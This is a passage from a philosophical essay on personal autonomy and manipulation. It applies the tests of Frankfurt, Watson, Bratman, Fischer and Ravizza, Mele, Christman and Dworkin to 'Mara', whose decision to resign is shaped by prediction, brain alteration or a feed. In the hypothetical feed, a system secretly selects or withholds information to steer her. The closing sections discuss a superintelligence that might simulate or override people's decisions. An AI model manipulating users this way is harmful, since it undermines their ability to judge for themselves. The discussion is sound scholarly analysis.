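Rummens and Cuypers suggest that people have something more useful than defiance, which they call "take-it-or-leave-it control". Someone with this control accepts a prediction in some conditions and rejects it in others. Mara might accept a friend's prediction that she will leave, but change her mind about leaving if she learns that a rival firm is using the prediction to manipulate her. She might also reconsider if she learns that the prediction relies on an urge she would rather not act on. Rummens and Cuypers only conjecture that free agency requires this control, and they think a deterministic mechanism could provide it. This control is a better candidate than defiance for a requirement of agency because it depends on Mara's reasons, but she can use it only if she finds out about the prediction and how it is made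 or used, and in the feed version the system shows her neither.

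## Tests that look at how a person's goals fit together now

Mara can reject a prediction because it relies on an urge she would rather not act on, but only if she has a view about which urges she wants to act on. Several philosophers use a person's views about their own urges to decide whether a goal is that person's own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on personal autonomy, every account of autonomy tries to distinguish influences that undermine self-government from those that are an ordinary part of it.

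Under a structural test, whether a person's goals are her own depends on how her desires, values and reasoning fit together when she acts, not on how she came to have them.

### Frankfurt: wanting to be moved by a desire

Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, notes that many animals want things and some seem to deliberate, but he thinks only people also have desires about their desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as leave a job, and a second-order desire is a desire to have some other desire. His example is a doctor who treats drug addicts and thinks he would help them better if he knew what the craving was like. The doctor wants to want the drug but doesn't want to take it, and might even lock it away in case the craving came.

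Frankfurt uses "will" for the desire that actually moves someone to act. A person has a "second-order volition" when she wants a particular desire to be her will. The doctor has no second-order volition in favour of his craving for the drug, because he doesn't want it to move him. For Frankfurt, a desire is fully a person's own when she acts on it and wants it to move her.

He illustrates this with three addicts who have the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict hates his addiction, tries everything to beat it and always gives in. He wants both to take the drug and to abstain, and both desires are literally his. But he sides with the desire to abstain, so he can fairly say that a force other than his own makes him take the drug. He resembles the gambler who despises himself as he drives to the casino.

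The willing addict is delighted to be addicted, and if his craving began to fade he would try to revive it. He could not stop even if he wanted to, so Frankfurt denies that his will is free. Yet he takes the drug freely, because he has made the craving his own by wanting it to move him to act.

The remaining addict doesn't care which of his desires wins. He may plan cleverly to get the drug, but he never considers whether he wants the craving to move him. Frankfurt calls him a "wanton", and counts all animals and very young children as wantons too. An adult can be one some of the time. If years of scrolling left Mara doing whatever the last article she read inclined her to do, without caring which inclinations she followed, she would have become more of a wanton.

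The test avoids a problem with the view that acting freely is just doing what you want, which implies that the unwilling addict acts freely every time he gives in. It also doesn't require much reflection. Frankfurt notes that some people who want to be kind are kind without effort, and that a person may form second-order volitions on a whim, with little thought about what is at stake. Frankfurt (2005) later described the underlying ability as a kind of detachment, in which people observe what they feel and approve or disapprove of it.

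But a second-order volition is only another desire, and Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asked why it should have any special authority. Suppose Mara wants to leave, wants to stay, and wants the desire to leave to be the one she acts on. This last desire adds to the conflict, and she might not care about it or might wish she didn't have it. A third-order desire could settle that, but the same question would arise about it, and so on.

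Frankfurt had foreseen this regress and replied that when someone commits herself decisively to a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so that no question about them remains. Watson found this arbitrary because it amounts to forbidding the step to the next higher order. Frankfurt later agreed that there was a problem and, as Peeters reports in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, called his earlier notion of decisive commitment "terribly obscure".

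His later work tries to explain it. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) describe his comparison with someone who adds up a column of figures and checks the total repeatedly. When this person decides that more checking isn't warranted, they stop for a reason, even though they could always check again. In the same way, Mara might ask herself several times whether she really wants to follow her desire to leave, find nothing in herself that opposes it, and reasonably stop asking.

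The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's supplement on compatibilism raises a difficulty for this version too. A weary addict may stop fighting her addiction because resistance is pointless. She no longer has any higher-order desire to abstain and thinks more deliberation would change nothing, but she has surrendered to the craving without making it her own. In 1994 Frankfurt therefore added that a person must take an active stance toward her will, and he called someone who does this without inner division "wholehearted". This requirement excludes the weary addict, but it relies on a difference between taking a stance and having one come over you, which is close to the difference the test was meant to explain.

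### Watson: agreeing with what a person values

Watson's own proposal replaces higher-order desires with values. He describes a woman who has a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath. She sees no value in drowning the child, not even a value that other considerations outweigh. Valuing something involves thinking it good, so a person can desire something without valuing it.

For Watson, a person's valuational system is the set of considerations that lead her to judge what is best, all things considered, and her motivational system is whatever moves her to act. She acts freely to the extent that the considerations behind her judgement are also what move her. A kleptomaniac steals intentionally, but his desire to steal operates independently of his judgement about what to do. Watson thinks people regard the theft as unfree for this reason, and that determinism is irrelevant.

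For Watson, a person's values are the aims and principles that she would defend in a cool moment, without deceiving herself. Strong feelings about right and wrong are not always values in this sense. Someone raised to believe that divorce is wicked may feel guilty at the thought of it long after she has stopped seeing any justification for staying married. Watson specifies a cool moment partly because a desire can temporarily influence a person's judgement. If Mara thinks her job is worthless only while she is furious with her manager, that judgement may express only her fury.

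This account is less vulnerable to the regress because Watson thinks people usually begin by asking what is worth doing, rather than which of their desires they want to win. If Mara judges that leaving is best, her reasons for leaving are also reasons to want her desire to leave to win. Her second-order volition follows from that judgement, so it doesn't have to give that desire its authority.

In 1992, J. David Velleman applied Watson's question to Watson's own view, asking why a person's values should represent her any more than her higher-order desires do. Watson's essay contains the start of an answer. Mara can reject any of her values, but only from the standpoint of others she keeps. If she rejected all of them at once, she would have no standpoint from which to reject anything.

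This shows that nobody can be alienated from all of her values, but not that whatever conflicts with them is alien to her. Frankfurt objected that people can identify with a desire without approving of it. Mara may think that reading thrillers until two in the morning wastes her time and still regard the habit as entirely her own.

### Bratman: fitting the policies that organise a life

Michael Bratman looks for the missing authority in the way people plan. *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (Bratman, 2000) describes adult humans as agents who reflect on their motives, make plans and policies in advance, and see themselves as persisting through the projects they begin, develop and complete. His test is whether a desire fits a person's self-governing policies, which are her standing commitments about how to run her life, including how much weight to give different considerations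 when she deliberates.

For instance, Mara may have decided years ago that her evenings are for her family and friends, and that a higher salary is no reason to give them up. This policy has shaped which jobs she applied for, where she lives and what she promised her sister. When the firm extends its hours and she resigns, her decision fits a pattern that runs through much of her adult life.

Bratman's answer to Velleman draws on theories of personal identity in the tradition of John Locke. On these theories, Mara is the same person as she was five years ago because of psychological links between then and now, such as memories and intentions she has carried out. Policies create and maintain many of these links. Bratman argues that because her policies help to make her one person over time, she is in control when they control what she does.

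Not every intention speaks for the person who has it. People sometimes form an intention against their better judgement and feel alienated from what they then do, as the review of *Structures of Agency* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out. A gambler may feel this way even about a weekend at the casino that he planned in detail. Bratman can reply that the plan for the weekend is not a self-governing policy and may well break one.

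The reply deals with the gambler but not with an outdated policy. Suppose a woman has worked after dinner every night for twenty years because her father insisted on it when she was a student. The habit has shaped her friendships, career and marriage, and one day she says she has been living by his rule. Bratman's account explains well why the policy is central to her life, but less well why it must be her own.

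### Fischer and Ravizza: responding to reasons

Some philosophers distrust metaphors such as a desire "speaking for" someone, and ask instead what the person controls. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza do this by examining the process that leads to an action, which they call its mechanism. In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*, they call the relevant kind of control "guidance control". On their finished account, which Fischer (2005) restates in *The Free Will Revolution*, a person has guidance control when she acts from a mechanism that is her own and moderately responsive to reasons.

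Responding to reasons involves both receptivity, the capacity to recognise reasons, and reactivity, the capacity to act on those one has recognised. The encyclopedia's supplement illustrates them with Matilda, who is having a wonderful time at a dance. She wouldn't stop waltzing for $100, but she needs money and would stop for $1,000. Her response makes sense if she would also stop for any larger sum, but if she would refuse $1,001, something is badly wrong with how she recognises reasons. If she hears that her mother has been injured and admits that she ought to go, but carries on dancing because she is enjoying herself, she is receptive to that reason but has not reacted to it.

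Fischer and Ravizza require a person to be able to recognise a range of reasons, some of them moral, that form a coherent and sane pattern (receptivity). They require much less of her ability to act on those reasons (reactivity). There need only be some good reason to do otherwise on which she would act. If people had to act on every good reason they recognised, nobody who knowingly did wrong would meet the standard, and Matilda would escape responsibility for neglecting her mother simply because she neglected her. Failing to act on a reason one sees is ordinary selfishness or weakness, whereas a person who can't see reasons in any sane pattern can't tell what there is to act on.

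Alfred Mele argued that this test requires too little reactivity. His example is Fred, whose fear of going outside has kept him at home for ten years and made him miss his daughter's wedding. Fred is even more afraid of fire, so he would have left the house if it had been burning. That single reaction seems enough for him to pass, even though hardly anything else would have made him leave.

Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, accept that Fred is morally responsible for staying at home but are not inclined to blame him. They say he differs from someone with a truly irresistible urge and from someone whose brain another person is controlling. They also hold that reactivity is "all of a piece", so a mechanism that can react to one reason can react to others the person recognises. This is hard to believe about Fred, though easier to believe about Mara if she breaks a promise to finish a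 project but would have kept it for double the salary. Even then, a critic can say that her response to money doesn't show that a promise could have moved her.

Moral responsibility also differs from ownership. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon separates how much control a person needs to be responsible for an attitude from what makes the attitude fully her own. Fischer and Ravizza are mainly concerned with control. A person in a rage can respond to many reasons while acting on a desire she will soon disown.

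### The four versions of Mara

Suppose Mara, in the forecast version, wants her wish for free evenings to move her, judges her evenings worth more than her salary, has long organised her life around them, and would stay if the firm shortened its hours. Her resignation then passes all four tests.

In the message version, she still passes if the message gives her accurate figures about other firms and she thinks them over. But if it inflames an old grudge and she resigns in anger, against her own judgement and her usual policy of sleeping on big decisions, she fails Watson's test and Bratman's. She also fails Frankfurt's if she doesn't want the grudge to move her. She may still pass Fischer and Ravizza's, since a large pay rise would have stopped her from resigning even while she was angry.

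Suppose Mara had carefully decided to stay, and whoever altered her brain added only an irresistible desire to leave. She would then hand in her letter despite her decision, like the unwilling addict who takes his drug.

| Test | Forecast | Message | Feed | Alteration (one irresistible desire) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt: does she want this desire to move her? | Yes | Yes, unless it works through a desire she rejects | As for the message | No |
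| Watson: does the desire agree with what she values? | Yes | Yes, unless it makes her act against her judgement | As for the message | No |
| Bratman: does the desire accord with her self-governing policies? | Yes | Yes, unless it makes her break them | As for the message | No |
| Fischer and Ravizza: is the process moderately responsive to reasons? | Yes | Yes, unless it stops her recognising or acting on reasons | Yes, if the process is only her own thinking | No |

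For the feed, the result of Fischer and Ravizza's test depends on what counts as part of the mechanism behind Mara's decision. If the mechanism is her own deliberation, she passes, because news of shorter hours would lead her to stay. If it includes the system, she fails, because the system would change the list and she would leave anyway, as in the adaptation test.

Critics complain that Fischer and Ravizza have no principled way to tell one mechanism from another. Ishtiyaque Haji, who defends a similar theory, suggests identifying the mechanism by the person's scheme of values and the desire that produces the action. Both are in Mara rather than the system, so on his suggestion she would pass.

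### Why the accuracy of the model drops out

On structural tests, how precisely a system models a person does not determine whose goals she is pursuing. This is the premise about ownership that was missing from the argument about finer modelling. Mara's second-order volitions, values, policies and responses to reasons are facts about Mara, and none changes when a system learns to forecast her better. If two identical Maras read the same articles in the same order, one because a system with an exact model chose them and the other by chance, they get the same result on the tests of Frankfurt, Watson and Bratman. They also get the same result on Fischer and Ravizza's test, provided that the mechanism is her own thinking.

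A better model can still affect the verdict indirectly, through what the system shows Mara. The system might find a list that persuades her by her own standards, or one that keeps her too angry and tired to have a calm moment. If the system's only goal is to get the letter onto her manager's desk, it has no basis for preferring the persuasive list, and the enraging one may work faster.

If this list had failed, the system would have tried something else. Frankfurt thinks such facts are irrelevant to responsibility. In his examples, as P. S. Greenspan describes them, people act for reasons of their own while, unknown to them, other causes are in place that would have had the same effect. Those causes do nothing, so it is hard to see how they could make the action less the person's own. The same applies to the lists the system didn't use. But the system also chose the list that Mara did read,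 and Frankfurt's examples don't show that this choice is equally harmless.

### Installing attitudes that match

The altered Mara fails because her new desire to leave her job clashes with everything else about her. A more skilful manipulator could prevent the clash by also installing a wish to be moved by that desire, a belief that the job is not worth having, a policy of changing employers every few years, and a readiness to reconsider for a sensible range of reasons. Mara would then pass every test in the table.

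Someone with an exact model of Mara might not need to change her much, because he could look for the smallest change that works. If she already values her evenings almost as much as her salary, he need only make her value them slightly more, and her own reasoning will lead her to the choice he wants. The tests don't distinguish this small change from one that turns her into someone else.

A feed that changed her gradually over twenty years could produce the same result without acting directly on her brain, if each change was consistent with the goals she already had.

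Frankfurt accepts that the altered Mara's choices can be her own doing. His 1971 essay considers a willing addict whom someone else has deliberately made into an addict, and suggests that the addict and the manipulator may both be fully responsible when the addict takes the drug. He compares them to two people who, unaware of each other, flick separate switches at the same moment, when either switch would have turned on the light. Each is fully, though not solely, responsible for the light. So Frankfurt can count Mara's resignation as hers without excusing the manipulator.

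When he later extends this to a person with an entirely new character, his reason is that circumstances beyond our control shape all of us, and he thinks it makes no difference whether those are natural forces or another person's designs. If Mara's attitudes were not hers because she didn't choose them, then nobody's would be. This is a good reply to the objection that she lacked control over her own formation, but it doesn't rule out some other difference between growing up and being altered overnight, such as the chance to question each new attitude as it arrives.

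*Implanted Desires, Self-Formation, and Blame* argues, much as Frankfurt does, that how a person acquires her values is largely irrelevant to moral responsibility. Watson's 1975 essay also sets no condition on what produced a person's values. Watson does ask whether a desire comes from her judgement or from appetite or upbringing, but a desire based on a judgement that had been installed in her would still count as coming from her judgement.

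Bratman's position is less clear. Fischer and Ravizza report his example of a neurosurgeon who secretly operates on him and gives him a new, harmonious set of desires that stays responsive to reasons. He says the surgeon deserves moral criticism but may still have created a responsible agent. The encyclopedia's supplement instead takes his emphasis on plans to mean that an alteration that cuts a person off from her past plans also undermines her responsibility. Even on that reading, the twenty-year feed would pass, because it never cuts her off from her past plans. So would manipulation that implanted her plans at birth, as in a case that Derk Pereboom uses against compatibilism.

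Fischer and Ravizza think that someone under significant direct manipulation lacks control, however well her attitudes fit together. Responsiveness to reasons can't explain why she lacks it, since a manipulator could install a responsive mechanism as easily as a desire. They rely instead on their requirement that the mechanism be the person's own, which she can meet only by having taken responsibility for it in the past.

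## Tests that look at how a person came to have their goals

In 1995, Alfred Mele described two women who would get the same result on any structural test. Ann and Beth have very different values until someone secretly brainwashes Beth overnight, turning her into a near copy of Ann. The next day, both women act the same way for the same reasons. Yet, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Beth does not seem free in the way Ann is. If that impression is right, the explanation must lie in their histories, because almost nothing else distinguishes them. A historical test therefore considers how a person acquired her desires and values, as well as how they fit together now.

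Mele's story of Art and Bart is about credit for a good deed, so it avoids the worry that we are reluctant to blame Beth only because we feel sorry for her. Art worked for years to become unselfish, and he now can't bring himself to refuse a homeless child's reasonable request for help. Bart enjoyed humiliating homeless people until last night, when someone implanted Art's values in him and erased the values that competed with them. This morning each man helps a child. Mele points out that on Frankfurt's view, if Art acts freely then so does Bart. Anyone who thinks Art deserves more credit disagrees with Frankfurt.

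### Bypassing, and values a person cannot shed

On Mele's 1995 account, a person does not hold a value autonomously if whatever produced it bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life and she cannot in practice get rid of it. Mele counts something as a person's value if she both wants it and believes it to be good. He still uses this deliberately thin definition in *Moral Responsibility* (2025).

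In *Brain Interventions, Moral Responsibility, and Control over One's Mental Life*, De Marco (2019) quotes Mele's list of the capacities. People can strengthen or weaken their desires and adjust their emotions to suit their judgements, resist motives that would bias their beliefs, and assess and change their values. If a colleague tells Mara that their firm cheats its customers, she can calm down, check the claim and consider whether the cheating is a good enough reason to leave.

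An influence bypasses these capacities if it produces an attitude without engaging them. *The Mystery of Mental Integrity* compares three ways of getting someone to think that the Earth is flat. A speaker could try to persuade her, a device could make her hear the same words by stimulating her auditory cortex, or a device could make her believe it without assessing the idea. Although the second method also acts on her brain, only the third takes away her chance to check the idea. The check need not be demanding. She only has to make sure that the idea broadly fits with what she already believes and values.

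The other part of the condition is whether she can shed the value once she has it. Michael McKenna, who uses the same idea, counts an attitude as unsheddable if, in normal deliberation, the person can neither eliminate nor weaken it by the time she acts. Suppose Mara wakes on Thursday with an implanted wish to leave and must decide by Friday. The wish is unsheddable if nothing she could do by then, such as having a long talk with her sister, would weaken it.

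Bypassing alone would be too broad a test. De Marco (2021) explains in *Nonconsensual neurocorrectives, bypassing, and free action* that everyday influences may often bypass a person's capacities for control. Indigestion can distract someone for a moment, and a rise in blood sugar can affect a decision. If every such influence made an action unfree, few actions would be free, so philosophers who rely on bypassing also require the change to be substantial. They make an exception for people who arrange the change themselves. If Mara chose a treatment that removed her fear of interviews, she used her capacities for control in choosing it.

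This kind of test doesn't require a manipulator. De Marco discusses a woman whose character changes because she passes through a strange electromagnetic field in the Bermuda Triangle. Mele also cites the real case of a man who became a paedophile because of a brain tumour and stopped being one after surgeons removed it. If bypassing is what matters, such changes can deprive people of ownership as effectively as Beth's brainwashers did.

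### Reflecting on where a desire came from

John Christman's test relies on the person's own view of her history. *History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele 1993) quotes Christman's 1991 version. A desire is autonomous if the person did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted had she done so. Her reflection must be uninhibited, minimally rational and free of self-deception. Suppose Mara's wish to leave grew over a year of conversations with her sister. Under Christman's test, the wish is her own if she noticed this and let it continue.

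Christman later changed the question to whether the person would feel alienated from the desire. Suppose Mara reflects at length on an adequate description of how her desire arose, and does so in varied conditions so that a passing mood doesn't decide the result. If she would then feel and judge that the desire had no acceptable place in the story of her life, it is not her own. The reflection must again be free of distortion. This version gives a more plausible result for a pianist who fought her childhood lessons and now loves to play. She resisted the development of her desire, but she doesn't feel alienated from it.

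Daniel Sharp and David Wasserman apply this idea to Jane, who has devoted her life to relieving poverty. During an operation, a neurosurgeon secretly makes her miserly and makes her approve of being miserly. Sharp and Wasserman hold that she is not fully responsible for acting on her miserliness if she would feel alienated from it on learning where it came from, even if she never finds out.

A manipulator could try to prevent this by ensuring that Jane would accept her miserliness whatever she learned. Sharp and Wasserman reply that she would then have lost the ability to reflect critically, so she would still fail the test. De Marco responds with the example of Sadie, whom a manipulator changes more subtly. She can still reject her new character and retains some dislike of how she got it, but the manipulator has weakened that dislike just enough to keep her from feeling alienated. Sadie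 passes Christman's test, although she seems no more responsible than Jane. This is a serious problem for a test based on what someone would think, because a manipulator with an exact model of that person knows in advance what they would think.

Gerald Dworkin's test depends less on her verdict. In *The Concept of Autonomy*, Dworkin (1981) holds that a person is autonomous only when she identifies with the influences that motivate her and makes them part of herself, and that this process must itself meet certain constraints. He calls this requirement procedural independence, and manipulation, deception and withholding relevant information can all destroy it. For example, Mara might sincerely endorse her wish to leave only because her manager has hidden the news that the firm will soon shorten its hours. These examples are clear, but they don't provide a general rule, because teachers also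 influence what their pupils come to identify with and leave out a great deal.

### Taking responsibility

Fischer and Ravizza require a person to have taken responsibility for the mechanism behind her action. To do this, she has to see that her choices have effects in the world, and that other people can fairly respond to her with attitudes such as gratitude and resentment. She also has to base these beliefs appropriately on her evidence. A child usually takes responsibility gradually, as she breaks things, shares things and finds out how people react. Once Mara has taken responsibility for her ordinary deliberation, she doesn't have to do so again for each decision. Beth never took responsibility for the process her brainwashers installed.

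Mele tests this requirement with Phil, a kind man who has long believed, for philosophical reasons, that nobody is an appropriate target for praise or blame. Overnight, a surgeon gives him the opposite belief. The next morning he helps to build a house for charity, as he often does, and thinks he deserves some credit. Few people would deny him credit because the belief came from a surgeon. The case suggests that even if a person must see herself as responsible, how she came to do so may not matter. It also suggests that Fischer and Ravizza's requirement has more to do with responsibility than with ownership, since Phil's wish to help was surely his own all along.

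A more damaging objection is that a manipulator could cause the whole process by which someone takes responsibility. If he arranged the evidence from which Mara learned that her choices matter, she might meet every part of the requirement because he wanted her to. Fischer and Ravizza could say that she acquired the beliefs inappropriately, but they would need to explain what made the process inappropriate, since much ordinary moral education is also deliberate.

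### Beings with no past

A being with no history poses a different problem for historical tests. Mele imagines Athena, who magically comes into existence with a full set of beliefs, desires and values, and can shed any value she likes. If she can do this instantly, her values seem to be her own from the first moment.

Athena is a problem only for tests that require a person to have had a certain kind of past. Fischer and Ravizza's test is one of these, at least if it requires her to have learned from the results of her own actions. Mele's test requires only that certain things have not happened to her. Nobody has bypassed Athena's capacities, because she had none until she appeared with her values already in place.

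One reply is that Athena is impossible, because on Donald Davidson's view of the mind, a being that came into existence this way would have no thoughts and so couldn't act. That reply works less well against what Mele calls "minutelings", because their thoughts have a suitable causal source in a real person's life. Scientists grow a human body without ever letting it wake, then give it the complete psychology of a real adult, including copies of the adult's memories. It wakes, makes one morally important decision, and dies within a minute. Mele takes no position on whether a minuteling is responsible for its decision. He thinks it is safest to require only the absence of a bad history, since that is enough to explain the difference between Ann and Beth.

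### The first values of a child

Nobody chooses her first values, and a newborn has no capacities for control that anyone could bypass. If people could be responsible only for acting on values they were responsible for having, no child could become responsible for anything. Mele concludes that anyone who thinks children grow into responsible people must reject that principle.

McKenna also suggests that the origin of a child's starting values makes no difference to her earliest responsible actions, since those values are a matter of luck however she gets them. Their content does matter, because some values are so objectionable that they would impair her as a moral agent.

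Mele replies with the example of Mickey, a kind boy who is just becoming old enough to be responsible for some of what he does. Manipulators replace his values overnight with those of a nasty child, and the next morning he gleefully does something unkind. It seems unfair to blame him. Mickey had already learned from the consequences of his behaviour and sometimes changed it, which gave him a little control over what he valued. The manipulators overrode the values he had formed this way.

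This reply works well for a child of Mickey's age, but it doesn't help with a newborn. If there is nothing yet to bypass, a test based on bypassing would accept the values of a child conditioned from birth. To fill this gap, Ishtiyaque Haji treats childhood as a separate stage and asks how an upbringing affects the child's ability to assess her values and act against them. On his view, if parents beat a girl until she is sweet, her sweetness is not authentic, because the beatings stunt that ability. It could have been authentic if they had instead explained why other people's feelings matter and let her argue.

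### Desires that fit narrow options

People also adapt their desires to their circumstances without anyone else altering those desires. A woman in a society that bars women from paid work may say, sincerely, that she has never wanted a job. The social theorist Jon Elster called such desires adaptive preferences and illustrated them with the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. He distinguished this unnoticed adjustment from that of someone who knows what she can't have and deliberately trains herself to want other things.

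Elster's distinction fits Mele's test well. If the woman's interest in work faded without her noticing, the process may have bypassed her capacities for control, and if she can no longer revive that interest, she may also be unable to shed the preference that replaced it. But the same could be true of a man who slowly stopped wanting to be a professional footballer after he failed to make the team. Either he too lacks ownership of his present goals, or the test has to distinguish unjust limits from ordinary ones. A test that did so would no longer depend only on how a person came to have her goals.

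On Christman's test, the result depends on how she would react to learning that she lost interest in work because it was closed to her. She might be furious, or she might say that she still prefers her life. Christman would accept the second answer if her reflection was sound. According to the review of *The Politics of Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he doesn't require people to be able to reject their deepest commitments, or to have had a wide choice of lives. Critics can object that her society also shaped the standards she reflects with. That may be true, but saying that her goals aren't her own would give other people an excuse to ignore what she says she wants, and one can condemn the ban on her working without saying that.

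### Whether reflection needs a clean history

The worry about her standards leads to a regress. Suppose Mara's approval of her desire counts only if the values behind the approval have a clean history. She would have to assess those values by other values, which would also need a clean history, and so on back to infancy. *Disputing Autonomy (2008)* describes structural theories, such as Frankfurt's and Bratman's, and procedural ones, such as Dworkin's, Christman's and Mele's, as two answers to the regress that threatened Frankfurt's higher-order desires. If so, the procedural theories may bring back the regress they were meant to answer.

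*Implanted Desires, Self-Formation, and Blame* recommends avoiding the problem by looking at what a person treats as a reason. If Beth knowingly hurts someone because she puts her own wishes first, she shows ill will toward the victim, and the victim can reasonably resent it without knowing where her attitudes came from. This argument is strong about blame but weaker about ownership, because an attitude can be real and harmful even if someone else put it there.

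A better way to stop the regress is to presume that a person's values are their own unless something specific went wrong. Contract law works similarly. A contract is normally valid unless, for example, someone used threats or deception, and nobody has to show that the signers formed all their preferences well. Mele's condition also works this way, since it only rules values out.

We still want to know when someone who has been through a bad process can recover. Mele's example is Paul, a selfish father to whom scientists give the values of a devoted one. Paul wonders about the change, reflects, and wholeheartedly approves before taking out a loan for his daughter's education. But the values he reflects with are also implanted, so his approval adds little. A year later, his approval may count for more. Suppose Paul has always valued his own happiness most, the scientists left that value alone,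 and he has learned that his children's welfare makes him happiest. He can now endorse his devotion from a standpoint the scientists did not give him. De Marco adds that recovery should be easier for someone with a single implanted desire, such as an urge to punch a friend, because she can assess it using values that are all her own.

### The altered Mara

In the alteration version, Mara usually fails these tests. A manipulator gave her the desire without engaging her capacities for control, so she fails Mele's 1995 test if she can't shed it before she resigns. She lacks Dworkin's procedural independence if her approval of the desire came from the same manipulation. She never took responsibility for the process that now moves her, and unless the manipulator has prepared her as carefully as Sadie, she would probably feel alienated from the desire if she learned how she got it. These results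 hold even if the manipulator also installed matching values and policies, which would be enough for her to pass the structural tests.

The verdict is less clear if he only makes her value her evenings slightly more. Mele's more recent condition doesn't cover this case, because it applies only when a sudden manipulation reverses long-standing values that the person was responsible for and that ruled out even wanting to do the thing in question. Mara's old values never ruled out leaving. De Marco suggests that the significance of a change might depend on how many attitudes it affects, how central they are, or how easily the person can resist them. The change is tiny by all of these measures. If we instead counted any change that determines the decision as significant, a rise in blood sugar that tipped a close decision would also deprive Mara of ownership.

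### The steered Mara

The feed version is harder because the system works through Mara's perception and reasoning. According to *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology*, writers on interventions in people's minds generally assume that people have the most control over influences they consciously perceive, because they can think about those influences. Mara can think about every article she reads, but she can't assess the selection because she doesn't know what the system left out or why.

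Mele would have to add that selecting someone's evidence can bypass her capacities for control before he could conclude that the feed deprives Mara of ownership. He could start from one capacity on his list, the capacity to stop motives from producing beliefs in ways that violate her principles for forming them. If Mara's principle is to hear both sides, the feed can make her violate it without her knowledge. But newspapers and friends do this too, so he would also have to say how much control she needs over her evidence.

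Christman would have to specify what counts as an adequate description of her history. "I read some articles about overwork and changed my mind" is true, and she could hear it without discomfort. She might react very differently to "a system tested ten thousand reading lists and gave me one that would make me resign". Even with the fuller description, she might resent the system and still be glad she left. The system could also be designed to make her pass Christman's test, by discarding every list that would leave her feeling alienated.

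Dworkin's test comes closest to giving a verdict. If the system hid news about shorter hours, it withheld relevant information, so she lacked procedural independence. But if it gave her every relevant fact and influenced her only through their order and timing, Dworkin would need an account of manipulation that covers the arrangement of true information.

Fischer and Ravizza would need to decide whether deliberating on material that a system has secretly selected is the same mechanism that Mara took responsibility for as she grew up. Fischer also says that a person should have a "reasonable and fair opportunity" to filter new attitudes through her character and practical reasoning. He would have to say whether that opportunity is fair when a system has chosen nearly everything she has to reason with.

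### Why upbringing is not automatically an exception

Parents also choose what a child reads and hears, often with a result in mind, and they start before she can object. If this kind of selection always meant that the resulting values were not a person's own, nobody would own the values they grew up with, but if it never did, any goals the feed shaped would count as the user's own.

Haji's standard avoids both results because it depends on what an influence does to a person's ability to assess and reject its effects. Ordinary upbringing usually passes because most parents teach their children to give reasons and ask questions, and don't control what the children learn from friends, teachers and books. An upbringing that isolates a child and punishes doubt fails, even if her parents love her and everything they tell her is true.

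If the system steers Mara only once, into resigning, her resignation probably passes the same standard, provided she can still learn about the system, look for what it left out and change her mind. The twenty-year feed fails if the system discards every list that would lead her to question it. But a system with an exact model of her might find lists that made her better at criticising her own values and also made her resign. By Haji's standard, she would still be resigning for a goal of her own, and anyone who disagrees would have to object to something other than the effect on her judgement.

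## Tests that ask what the person would have become otherwise

Historical tests use only the life Mara has lived, and in the feed version the system chose much of what happened in it. It may help to also consider the lives she could have lived instead. Her wish to leave seems to come more from her than from the system if she would have formed it under most other influences too, and more from the system if she would have formed it only after reading the list the system picked.

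### The collection of life histories

*Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* turns this idea into a standard for which decisions are legitimately a person's own. The author notes that outside events change people but not what a self-contained program computes, and that a superintelligence might be able to change someone fundamentally. The author therefore considers every life story a person could have, in full detail, with one for each set of influences she might meet.

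In one of Mara's histories, her sister talks to her about overwork and she leaves. In another, a kinder manager arrives and she stays. What she does in each history depends on the influences she meets there. But the full list of what she would do after each set of influences is the same whichever set she actually meets. This is why the author says that the whole collection of histories does not depend on what actually happens.

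The author then removes the pathological histories, such as those in which something rewrites Mara's brain. Some of the remaining histories might contain no superintelligent AI or extremely skilful swindler. In others, she might gradually get better at thinking, with harmless tools for working out what to do. Her decisions across all these remaining histories, taken together, are the standard for what she would legitimately decide. The author thinks this is far more objective than seeing what she would ask for when facing a superintelligence directly.

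However, the collection is independent only of events after its starting point. If a system has been shaping Mara for twenty years, histories that begin with her as she is today will carry its influence, and the test will treat that influence as part of her. Starting at her birth avoids this problem, but then the collection includes Maras who grew up in other countries and never heard of her firm. It is hard to see why their decisions should settle whether she may leave the firm. The author does not choose a starting point.

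### Her own decision and her typical decision

It is also unclear how to apply the standard to a particular decision. Suppose Mara stays in her job in 70 of her 100 legitimate histories. In real life nobody steers her, but she happens to meet an old friend on a train, thinks about their conversation for a week and resigns. If a decision is hers only when it matches what she does in most of her histories, her resignation is not hers, which is hard to believe.

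The test could instead require only that her actual life be one of the legitimate histories. Her resignation would then be her own, but the other 99 histories would not affect the result. The test would depend on what happened in her actual life, as the historical tests do.

Matching what a person does in most of her possible histories is not enough to make a decision her own either. If Mara leaves in 70 of her histories, someone who alters her brain to make her want to leave produces the decision she would probably have reached. The decision is still imposed on her, just as a forged signature is still a forgery if the person would have signed.

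The collection seems better suited to working out what a superintelligence should do on Mara's behalf if it aims to respect her. The author suggests a similar use in a comment, offering the collection as a replacement for "coherent extrapolated volition", Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought better.

### Why a superintelligence could not decide for her

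The author claims that a superintelligence could not make Mara's decisions for her, or even help her much with them. The legitimate histories exclude its influence unless she asks for help within them, and too much help would make a history illegitimate. To find out what she decides in those histories, the superintelligence has to follow her deliberation closely enough to get her answers. So somebody still has to work through the hard decisions as Mara would, even if that happens inside a machine.

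This is largely true by definition, because if a decision counts as Mara's only when it comes from her own deliberation, nobody can produce one any other way. But a superintelligence could still decide what happens to her. The author accepts that it might ignore people altogether, as an asteroid would, and that the people whose decisions it follows might exist only in its imagination. Mara's decisions could therefore remain necessary, in the author's sense, even if there were no living Mara to make them. The author admits this may be too transhumanist for most readers.

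One commenter thought the real danger was that people would defer to the AI and never develop skills such as controlling their short-term urges. The author replied that the post was a response to a different claim, that people would naturally become unnecessary. This reply doesn't answer the commenter's worry about living people.

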